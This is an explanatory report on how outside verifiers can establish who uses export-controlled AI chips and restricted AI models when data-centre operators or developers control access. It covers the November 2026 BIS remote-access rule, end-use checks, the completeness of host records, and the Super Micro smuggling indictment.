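# Third-party verification of who receives controlled AI compute and restricted AI models when the host controls distribution

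## Who controls access and what an outside verifier has to establish

In third-party verification of access, a body independent of both supplier and user checks who actually uses a restricted resource. In artificial intelligence (AI), the restricted resources are chips and models. Governments control the advanced chips that companies use to train and run large models. In the United States, this is done by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. AI developers withhold some of their most dangerous models from the public and give only selected users access. The party that sets a restriction rarely admits the users itself. A data-centre operator, a cloud company or the developer does that, and usually keeps the only detailed record of whom it admitted.

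### The four parties

Suppose 10,000 American-made chips go to a data centre in a country on good terms with the United States. The chip designer may have sold them directly, or to a server maker that sold them to a distributor, which sold them to a local reseller. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes resellers as the most diffuse part of this chain, with a few large distributors supplying many small firms around the world. The data-centre operator installs the chips and rents them out. One tenant, a local software firm, rents 2,000 chips and sublets most of them to a client of its own. The exporter has never met the software firm or its client.

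In this example, BIS is the restricting authority, which sets the conditions on access. The operator is the host, which holds the chips and decides in practice who may use them. The recipient is the person or organisation that ends up using the computing power, here the software firm's client, two contracts away from the host. An outside verifier is a body independent of the host and recipient that checks who the recipients are. BIS officers, another government's inspectors or a private auditor can be the verifier.

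The exporter doesn't fit neatly into any of these roles. Avellar and Grunewald count exporters, along with BIS and government-accredited auditors, among the parties that could carry out checks. An exporter is outside the host's business, but it hopes to sell the host more chips, so its findings deserve less weight.

### Possession and use

A barred company can use a chip from another continent while the chip stays at its approved address with its serial number intact. This is usually called remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. The tenant sends its code and data over a network and gets the results back, without any hardware changing hands.

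BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user. This mattered little until Washington began to bar restricted-country companies, meaning those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another destination under a US arms embargo, from acquiring the best chips. Even then, it appeared that these companies could rent time on the chips in third countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS did not move to license large-scale access of this kind until November 2026, with the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

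Possession and use also leave different evidence. Customs officers, carriers and warehouses record the movement of chips, and the host controls few of those records. A change of user shows up mostly in the host's own account register, invoices and logs of which machines ran whose work. An operator could reassign 2,000 chips from one tenant to another in an afternoon without moving any of them. Diversion, meaning that chips or access reach someone other than the approved recipient, can therefore happen through a change of location or a change of user, and a verifier who has confirmed the chips' address has ruled out only the change of location.

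### Where, who and what for

Avellar and Grunewald divide the verifier's work into three questions: whether the chips are still where the authority allowed them to be, whether the people who acquire or use them are legitimate, and whether anyone is using the computing power for a prohibited purpose. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the other two.

The basic technical aid for verifying location is attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. A verifier sends a fresh challenge, and the chip returns a reply that only a holder of that key could have produced. A serial number sticker is much easier to forge. However, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts the key can make a different chip answer in the original's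 place. They considered it unclear how well Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, protects its key. Even a perfect attestation doesn't identify the person logged in to the chip.

The standard tool for that second question is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a supplier establishes a customer's identity, owners and purposes. According to Avellar and Grunewald, an exporter doing the simplest check collects a company's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. In a more thorough check, the exporter traces ownership to the people who ultimately control the company and compares their names with government lists. BIS guidance forbids "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from talking about what they want the chips for.

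Two limits of KYC matter in the example. It screens a buyer before the sale and cannot monitor what happens afterwards. It also normally reaches only one link along the chain. The exporter checks the reseller or the operator, the operator checks the software firm, and whether anybody checks the client depends on the software firm. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) warns that suppliers and operators may now need information about their customers' customers that existing contracts may not give them.

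The third question, what the chips are for, is probably the hardest. A tenant may say it forecasts the weather while training a model for a military intelligence service. Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to distinguish types of work by outside signs such as power consumption when a capable adversary is trying to disguise the work. A verifier can compare the declared purpose with the tenant's known line of business, but a front company with a plausible trade would pass. Looking for unusually large consumption could also miss some of the most worrying uses, including work on weapons of mass destruction, which Avellar and Grunewald concede may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

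Quantity still matters, because no authority can investigate everyone who rents eight chips for a weekend. Two easily confused measures are in use. One, total processing performance (TPP), describes what a chip is capable of. It is roughly the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it operates on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, as does one that performs 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The formula includes bit length so that a chip doesn't score higher for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) explains that the American controls of October 2023 covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as some weaker ones. The Bureau of Industry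 and Security (BIS) measures a whole cluster by adding up the TPP of its chips. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips come to 12 million, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a FLOP count is the total performed over a period. A tenant that runs 1,000 of the chips just described for 30 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed performs about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A tenant with 100 chips reaches the same total in 300 days. The first tenant would reach a limit on capacity long before the second, but both would count equally against a limit on accumulated FLOP. The verifier therefore needs to know which the restricting authority has limited, because checking capacity requires a snapshot of what each tenant can use, while checking accumulated FLOP requires a history of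 use.

Definitions of verification differ on how sure the verifier must be. Avellar and Grunewald define it as obtaining information that determines, with a high degree of confidence, whether someone has violated the controls. Scher and Thiergart require only that a process give one party greater confidence that another is keeping the rules. Their definition is looser even though they plan for a more demanding opponent, states that might spend billions of dollars on evading an agreement. They want checks that would, for instance, make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. Avellar and Grunewald also consider state-linked buyers, along with shell companies and professional brokers, but they regard a check as worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive. That standard seems reasonable for a commercial operator who might be careless about tenants, but it looks weak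 where the host is a state, or answers to one, and wants the barred tenant in.

### Whether the host's records are complete

Control by the host raises a fourth question, which is whether the operator has disclosed every tenant. Suppose the operator gives the verifier a list of six tenants. The verifier picks two, reads their contracts, traces their owners and finds every detail correct. This check could not reveal a seventh tenant missing from the list, because the verifier drew the sample from the list.

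*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its framework on this difference. A verifier must check the declared (self-reported) uses and also establish that there are no undeclared ones. Establishing the latter requires accounting for all use of known data centres and ruling out hidden data centres and hidden stocks of chips. The seventh tenant is an undeclared use of a known data centre, while a second hall across town, filled with chips that no inspector has heard of, is a hidden data centre.

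In a known data centre, a verifier can compare the chip-hours available with the chip-hours in the tenants' job records. Ten thousand chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the recorded jobs add up to 6 million, 1.2 million are unaccounted for, equivalent to nearly 1,700 chips running all month. Those chips may have been idle or under repair, or an unrecorded tenant may have used them. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as a registry of chip activity whose entries a verifier can confirm, and the data centre then has to show that too few unaccounted hours remain for a violation.

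The declared hours can add up even when the operator is hiding a user. If the building holds 12,000 chips and the operator declares only 10,000, the hours for those 10,000 can balance while anyone uses the other 2,000. The operator could also record the seventh tenant's work under the software firm's account, so that every hour is accounted for but some are attributed to the wrong customer. Detecting the undeclared chips requires a chip count from a source other than the host. Detecting the false attribution requires evidence about the people using the chips, which a chip count can't provide.

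An independent count of chips is hard to get. Avellar and Grunewald note that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, but these cover past shipments and do not show what a site holds today. Scher and Thiergart would start counting at the factory, because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centres and AI chips look much like other computer hardware from a distance. This works better for new chips than for old ones, because millions were already in circulation when they wrote in 2024 and they knew of no central register.

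Nuclear inspectors have made the same distinction for decades, between the correctness and the completeness of a state's declarations. An article in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) states that the agency cannot effectively address completeness without a high level of cooperation from the state concerned. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 137 states that had accepted both its standard inspection agreement and an additional protocol that gives it wider access. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the declared material because it was still evaluating possible undeclared activity. IAEA inspectors have treaty rights that nobody checking AI chips has yet.

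Relying on cooperation is awkward when the verifier needs help from the party under scrutiny. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their proposed checks depend to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip owner, who supply the documents. Baker and colleagues therefore add sources outside the host's records, including whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear, but a technician who remembers a tenant missing from the invoices can expose the omission.

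### When the host is an AI developer

A developer that keeps a restricted model on its own servers is a host in the same sense as the data-centre operator. The model is essentially a file of numbers called weights. Users send requests and receive answers without holding the file, so possession is separate from use. Often the developer also sets the conditions of access, for example through a trusted-access programme that admits only vetted users, which makes it both the restricting authority and the host. BIS introduced an export control on the weights of some models in January 2025, but never enforced it and removed it in November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

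For restricted models, the verifier has to answer slightly different versions of the same four questions: how many copies of the weights exist and on whose machines, which people work behind each approved account, what they ask the model to do, and whether the developer's logs contain every request. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring all running copies of a model difficult but critical to many possible rules. They see promise in using strong security to stop the weights from leaving a data centre, and then watching that data centre closely.

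The developer's case is harder in some respects. No factory record shows how many copies of a model exist, and making another costs almost nothing. The logs that would show who used the model, and for what, also contain users' questions and documents, which the developer has good reason to keep from outsiders. Small gaps in the records may also matter more, because someone barred from a restricted model might need only a single account for an evening. Baker and colleagues designed their framework for activity involving thousands of chips over several months, where a small gap may not matter. In the earlier example, one per cent of the month's chip-hours is 72,000, too little for a large training run.

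## The rules that oblige hosts to disclose their customers

A data-centre operator in Malaysia or Brazil has no general duty to tell the US government who its tenants are, and American officials can't enter the building on their own authority. But Washington can influence the operator's next delivery of chips. BIS uses this influence to make suppliers ask about the tenants, and to put the delivery at risk if the operator refuses to answer.

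### How export law reaches a foreign data centre

US export law still applies to goods after they leave the country. The Export Administration Regulations cover the first shipment abroad, any later shipment from one foreign country to another (a reexport), and a change of user or use within a foreign country (an in-country transfer). They also cover many advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The November 2026 rule keeps the worldwide scope of that provision, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Foreign products with only a small share of American parts are usually exempt from the regulations. However, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that resellers can no longer rely on this exemption if they know that the chips inside a product, such as Nvidia chips in a server built in Malaysia, will go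 to a use covered by the new control.

BIS puts pressure on the host indirectly, by making the supplier's need for a licence depend on whom the host serves. A supplier that ships without a required licence breaks US law, so it has to ask about the host's customers first. A host that won't answer keeps the chips it has but may not get any more. This threat should work well against an operator that plans to expand or replace ageing chips, but less well against one that has all the chips it wants or can buy them from someone beyond the reach of US law.

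The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also puts pressure on the host's government. It intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists possible responses: restrictions on their exports to the United States, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower standing in the American export-control system. BIS could also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List, a register of parties that need a licence to receive specified American goods.

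The underlying rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately while the agency collects comments for 60 days. Following an executive order, it uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The law firm WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

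### The licence threshold

The central provision, section 744.24 of the regulations, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips, or servers containing them, are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries. BIS reviews applications case by case. According to WilmerHale, there is no exception for data centres that American companies operate abroad.

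The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, counts 22 restricted countries besides Macau, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Because the ultimate parent's location matters, a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS had issued guidance on overseas subsidiaries on 31 May 2026.

The threshold equals about 750 H100s, at roughly 16,000 TPP each. If the software firm's client in the earlier example has 1,500 chips and a parent company in Shenzhen, it has access to 24 million TPP. That is twice the threshold, although the client uses only 15 per cent of the building.

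WilmerHale considers the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence, as a low-volume order. The Biden administration published that rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, in January 2025, but BIS never enforced it.

The threshold applies to capacity and does not limit accumulated FLOP. A company could run 750 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed for a year, performing just under 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, without the host needing a licence. To check the threshold, a verifier needs to know how much capacity each restricted tenant can use and at which sites.

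BIS adds up capacity across linked data centres, which the rule defines as centres whose network connection lets them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole" (quoted in Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access*, 2026). An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by dividing a tenant's chips between two linked data centres. The table applies the threshold to five arrangements, assuming an H100 has a TPP of 16,000.

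| Restricted-country tenants and their H100s | Computing power | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One tenant with 700 chips at one site | 11.2 million TPP | No |
| One tenant with 1,500 chips at one site | 24 million TPP | Yes |
| One tenant with 400 chips at each of two linked sites | 12.8 million TPP | Yes |
| Three unrelated tenants with 300 chips each at one site | 14.4 million TPP together, 4.8 million each | Disputed |
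| One tenant with 500 chips at each of four unconnected sites | 32 million TPP together, 8 million per site | Apparently not |

The case of the three tenants is uncertain because, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule does not make clear whether an operator must combine the access of separate restricted customers. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, which suggests that the operator must combine it, and a cautious operator would.

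The last case looks like a gap. If four independent operators each rent 500 chips to the same company, each can truthfully report that it is below the threshold. Only a body that collects customer records from all four could calculate the total. BIS could ask for those records, but the duties in section 744.24 fall on each supplier and operator separately.

### Changes of tenant after delivery

Export controls have traditionally applied when goods move, so an operator could avoid them by buying chips for local customers and renting them to a Chinese company a month later. BIS now treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer. An operator that increases a restricted tenant's allocation from 500 chips to 1,000 has therefore transferred chips and needs a licence, even if the hardware stays where it is.

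The duty falls on whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. So that operators know this, BIS requires a supplier that ships without a licence to warn the recipient that it needs authorisation to switch to the restricted use later. The supplier must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

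The date of each change in the tenant list therefore matters to an outside verifier. The supplier has an obvious opportunity to ask about tenants when it ships chips, but much less reason to ask again unless the operator orders more. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to find a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers, which most billing systems were presumably not built to do.

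### Customers acting for someone else

A restricted company could also stay off the tenant list by paying an unrestricted company to do its computing. BIS tries to prevent this by extending the control to computing power supplied "for" a restricted company as well as "to" it. The preamble covers unrestricted tenants that train AI models for a restricted company, take part in such training, or provide models to one.

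The third situation is much broader than the others. If a Singaporean developer rents 1,000 H100s to build a general-purpose model and then supplies the model to a retailer in Shanghai, it is providing a model to a restricted-country company. On a literal reading, this could bring all 1,000 chips within the control, even if the retailer is a minor customer. The operator would need to know who the developer sells to as well as who owns it.

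Holland & Knight notes that the control applies when the exporter has reason to know of such an arrangement, so a supplier has to ask but can comply without discovering every hidden client. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may have to amend their contracts with tenants to obtain the necessary information, and that tenants may have to do the same with their own customers.

### When silence counts as knowledge

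When a licence requirement depends on what a supplier knows, the supplier has a reason not to find out how its chips will be used. BIS therefore requires the supplier to obtain sufficient information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether restricted-country companies own or control any of its customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the supplier has a red flag, a warning sign that it must resolve before going ahead. Until it does, BIS presumes the supplier knows the chips are going to the prohibited use.

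For an order of 2,000 chips, the supplier asks the operator how it screens its customers and who owns those customers. If the answers are adequate, this provision requires a licence only if they show restricted tenants above the threshold. If the operator withholds this information as confidential, the supplier has to get it some other way, apply for a licence or turn down the order. Steptoe adds that missing information from the final user of the computing power can also raise a red flag, and that the presumption can apply to the data centre as well as its supplier.

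This provision is the closest the rule comes to compulsory disclosure, but the operator discloses to a supplier, not to an independent inspector. The supplier keeps the records and must be able to provide them. According to Holland & Knight, the supplier needs information about the operator's checks and about restricted ownership among the operator's customers. An operator could perhaps supply that without handing over a complete tenant list.

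The presumption should also be more effective against careless operators than against those willing to falsify their records. An operator that refuses to answer raises a red flag immediately, but one that describes a thorough screening procedure and leaves out a restricted tenant may raise none, because the supplier sees only the operator's account of its customers.

BIS can act on evidence from elsewhere by informing a company that specified items need a licence for a particular person or destination, whatever the company knew beforehand. If intelligence or a whistleblower points to a hidden tenant, BIS can use this notice to stop further deliveries to the operator without first proving that the supplier was negligent.

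### Existing tenants and the recommender exemption

Many operators were already serving Chinese companies when the rule appeared. BIS gave those supplying a significant volume of computing power 90 days to obtain a licence to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates that the period ends on 17 February 2027 and stresses that the operator must have the licence by then. Applying by that date isn't enough, so an operator could miss the deadline because BIS was slow.

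The scope of this transition is unclear. The rule does not define "significant volume", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, although Steptoe takes it to mean 12 million TPP or more. A more basic problem, according to WilmerHale, is that BIS did not identify the specific prohibition that the licence would lift. The stated penalty, a threat to the operator's future supply, is at least consistent with the rest of the scheme. Suppliers of hardware already in transit had a separate 30-day grace period to complete delivery under the old rules.

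Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or videos to show a customer, are exempt, so restricted companies can use any amount of capacity for them. BIS considers that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. To qualify, a system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest content, products or services, which excludes systems that generate new content. The exporter must also report the arrangement to BIS, according to WilmerHale.

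The exemption matters commercially because large online retailers and social media companies run recommender systems on a huge scale. It is also hard to verify. A host can't tell from a tenant's identity whether 5,000 chips only rank videos or also train a language model at night. Because of the word "exclusively", a single unrelated job is enough to lose the exemption, but somebody has to notice the job, and a report based on the tenant's description of its own work would not reveal it.

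### The five added destinations

BIS also imposed a simpler control on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher than normal risk of diversion. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there regardless of the intended use or how few restricted tenants the data centre has. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs. A separate requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved entities.

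Four of the five (Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand) had already risen into the top ten importers of AI chips as Washington tightened its controls on China, according to National Law Review. The article attributes this largely to data centres that sold computing time to Chinese companies, and probably also to smuggling. Import totals alone can't show how much each contributed.

Requiring a licence for every shipment gives BIS information before the chips leave, so it doesn't have to rely on a supplier noticing a suspicious tenant. According to Steptoe, BIS will also consider how effective the country's own export controls are and whether its government works with BIS on enforcement when it reviews an application. This gives the governments of all five countries a reason to examine their data centres more closely, since lax supervision could delay chips for every operator in the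 country.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this destination requirement if BIS receives monthly reports. Law firms disagree about who files them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names the recipient, while WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster name the supplier. The second reading has more support, and under it BIS would again get its information from a seller. American operators remain subject to section 744.24, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese tenants.

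### Chip tests for sales to China

Ten months earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had made it easier to sell some of the same chips directly to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, changed how it reviews licence applications for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100. Steptoe gives the limits as a TPP of 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips below both limits can receive case-by-case review, while applications for more powerful ones face a presumption of denial.

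The Federal Register sets out several conditions the applicant must meet. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau combined can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter also has to show that its Chinese orders won't use factory capacity needed for American ones.

Every shipment must undergo third-party testing of the chips' performance before it leaves the United States. A laboratory can find that a chip stays below 21,000 TPP and so qualifies for the more lenient review. The testing does not show who will use the chip in Shanghai, and it ends before the recipient takes delivery.

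The condition on users relies on the host instead. The ultimate consignee, the party in China that receives the chips, must use rigorous know-your-customer procedures to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties. A Chinese data-centre operator therefore screens its own tenants. The laboratory's independence does not make that screening more reliable, so the hardware certificate can be accurate even when the operator's customer list is incomplete.

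Under the two rules, a Chinese company may receive H200s in China if BIS approves the exporter's application, while its use of more than about 750 of them in Malaysia requires a licence under section 744.24. Both rules allow case-by-case approval, but only the January rule requires an outside laboratory, and neither requires an independent check of the final users.

### The Data Center Validated End-User programme

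The *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had on the books between 2024 and 2026, would have given the agency a more direct view of hosts. It extended an older scheme for trusted foreign buyers to data centres in specified countries. Once BIS had approved an operator, exporters could send it chips without applying for a licence each time. In return, the operator had to report to BIS and accept on-site reviews by American officials.

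Later conditions applied to companies that BIS had approved to run data centres in several countries. According to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile, these companies had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a country they had not declared. Some also had to keep at least 75 per cent of their total AI computing power within a group of listed countries. Chips owned by parent companies and subsidiaries counted towards the total, so an operator couldn't avoid the limit by placing the excess in an affiliate.

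BIS removed the data-centre programme in November 2026 along with the AI Diffusion Rule. Under the programme, an approved operator would have accepted inspection in exchange for easier supply and dealt directly with BIS. Under section 744.24, an operator can often avoid a licence by satisfying its supplier. This section covers many more data centres, including those that would never have applied for approval, but it gives BIS less first-hand knowledge of each one.

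The older programme wouldn't have established who the tenants were either. Its requirement of sixty days' notice of a shipment would have helped officials track the chips, but it wouldn't have covered a change of tenant in the same building. An on-site review could reveal such a change only if officials examined customer records as well as the machines.

### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its authority to control exports of goods, software and technology. BIS had long advised that supplying computing capacity did not involve an export to the user. WilmerHale argues that the November rule appears to extend BIS's authority from the chips to a service, including one that a foreign company provides outside the United States. The firm questions whether the Act allows every part of this extension.

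Critics can point out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended the 2018 law to remote use of controlled technology through the cloud. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It had not become law when BIS issued its rule in November. BIS would seem to have had little need for the bill if it already had the power, although agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have.

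The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the new control as a logical extension of existing ones. It still regulates the hardware, because it treats a change in what the chips are used for as a transfer that needs a licence. The disagreement is therefore about whether an operator transfers a chip when it gives a new tenant a password. The supplier's duty to obtain a licence before shipping seems easier to defend, since a shipment is plainly an export. The operator's duty when no chips move seems easier to challenge, and without it the rule would have much less effect on chips already abroad.

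From October 2023, BIS regulations required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. In the preamble, BIS now interprets this requirement as having always covered cases where such a company was the exclusive or main remote user of a data centre, using more than half of its total computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement under this interpretation to report themselves. National Law Review calls the interpretation retroactive, and Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

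The claim may discourage the disclosure that the rest of the rule depends on. Suppose a Chinese company has rented 60 per cent of a Malaysian data centre since 2024. To keep serving it after February 2027, the operator must apply for a licence and describe the arrangement. That description could be evidence that the chips' exporter broke the 2023 requirement. An operator that wants to stay on good terms with its supplier therefore has a reason to end the contract quietly or leave the company out of its records.

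## Checking that the chips are where the host says they are

An operator can leave a tenant out of its records more easily than it can hide 10,000 chips. The chips fill racks and draw power at a physical site, which outsiders can inspect. BIS makes such inspections through end-use checks, in which officials visit the buyer of an exported item to confirm that the buyer still has it and uses it as declared.

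### How an end-use check works

BIS makes some checks before it grants a licence, mainly to find out whether the buyer is a genuine business. It makes others after delivery, which it calls post-shipment verifications, and only these can show where a chip has ended up.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, describes the procedure in *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls*. A BIS analyst searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments and proposes which ones to check. Once a supervisor agrees, the analyst notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer stationed abroad then arranges a date through the US embassy and the foreign government, and visits the site. BIS had 11 of these officers during the period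 audited, and it sent pairs of agents from the United States to countries the officers didn't cover.

The officer has no power to enter a foreign building without the company's consent, and also needs the government's consent if the government insists on it. The host therefore usually knows that a visit is coming.

After the visit, the officer recommends one of three ratings, and the supervisor makes the final decision. A favourable rating means the user has the item and is complying with the licence and the regulations. An unfavourable rating means the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user or place. An unverified rating means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access or couldn't be found. The analyst must put companies rated unfavourable or unverified on an internal watch list, so that BIS examines their later licence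 applications more closely. An unfavourable rating should also lead to an investigation, and a company with an unverified rating can be added to the public Unverified List.

Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS cited the nearly 20 per cent rated unfavourable or unverified as proof that the checks work. That is partly fair, but in most of those cases the officer had failed to establish the facts.

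The auditors also doubted whether the analysts were choosing the right shipments. One analyst searched transactions from the past 12 months, another went back five years, and none of the eight carried out a risk assessment. Of 157 checks the auditors examined, 111 had no shipping documents or evidence from the visit in BIS's case system. The analysts later produced papers for 79 of these, but for seven they found nothing, not even the officer's report. A favourable rating is of little use to anyone checking BIS's work if no evidence supports it.

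### Checks that BIS never carried out

The same office examined China and Hong Kong in a June 2026 audit of BIS's efforts to keep civilian technology from strengthening China's military. American exporters made 9,349,553 exports there in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and BIS approved 642 post-shipment checks, about one for every 14,600 exports.

When the auditors reviewed the files, 99 of the 642 checks were still open. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, which covered goods worth $1.75 million. The other 76 were past their deadlines, which give an analyst ten days to submit a favourable result and five days to submit any other. Half of those 76 had been open for more than a year. In most cases an officer had made the visit, but the analyst had not rated the result or sent it to a supervisor. Analysts therefore failed to open five investigations and left Chinese companies off the watch list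 in 13 cases.

The auditors blamed BIS's management. The case system can't alert anyone to an overdue check, so supervisors have to open each file to find one. BIS's managers learned about the 99 open checks from the audit.

These failures are separate from obstruction by a host. When a company refuses a visit, the officer can record an unverified rating, which BIS can act on. If nobody attempts the visit, there is no rating and the company can go on buying. The auditors did not publish the ratings for all 642 checks, so their report can't show how often Chinese companies or officials obstructed a check.

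The figure of one in 14,600 covers all exports, including farm produce and much else that no officer would visit, so it is also not the inspection rate for AI chips. BIS had raised this objection to the earlier audit, adding that most American exports fall outside its jurisdiction. Neither audit gives a rate for advanced chips alone, which would be more useful. BIS accepted both recommendations in the June report. It disputed only the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, on the grounds that end-use checks are one part of enforcement. The Office of Inspector General replied that these checks are still BIS's primary means of verifying that nobody has diverted an export.

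### When the host's government controls the visit

China allows American officials to make these visits only through its Ministry of Commerce, under a 2004 understanding between the two governments. The ministry arranges the visit and its officials attend. It can stop a check by not answering the request, even if the company would agree to the visit.

On 7 October 2022, the day it announced controls on advanced chips for China, BIS adopted a policy of restricting exports to a company when a government prevents BIS from checking it. If the government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. Once the company is listed, exporters can no longer use licence exceptions for it, and they must obtain a signed statement from it before making shipments that need no licence. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts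 the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

A company that might lose its American supplies has reason to press its own ministry to allow a visit. BIS approved 62 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022 and 238 in the following year, which began six days before the new policy. The increase is consistent with the threat having worked, but China was also lifting its pandemic restrictions that year, and the figures include approved checks that never took place.

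The policy can punish an honest company for its government's conduct. It also allows about four months before BIS begins to impose the heaviest penalty, which is enough time to empty a server hall. And it works only if BIS follows through. In the checks related to Russia and Belarus, none of the 29 unverified cases from fiscal year 2022 led to a place on the Unverified List, and only eight of the 65 from 2023 did. One company had not responded to BIS and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody put its name forward, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

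American officers will need the ministry's permission to see AI chips as well, if deliveries to China go ahead. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

### The Super Micro indictment

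Access alone doesn't guarantee a reliable inspection. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The article stresses that these accusations do not establish guilt.

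The inspection is the part of the case that matters most for verification. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the real servers had already left for China, so the conspirators set up non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the visit.

If the allegation is true, the inspectors had physical access and saw objects that matched their paperwork. Inspectors can't catch someone who has the same list they do just by comparing stickers with it. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want companies to send the names and credentials of their representatives in advance, so inspectors can check them on arrival. They also recommend examining labels for tampering and testing whether the equipment works.

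The strongest test Avellar and Grunewald mention is to switch on a chip and have it attest to its identity. A replica would fail because it lacks the secret key. The inspector should choose the machine and should probably disconnect it from outside networks, since a real chip elsewhere could otherwise respond in its place. Attestation takes longer than reading a label, so they suggest screening quickly by serial number and then confirming with attestation.

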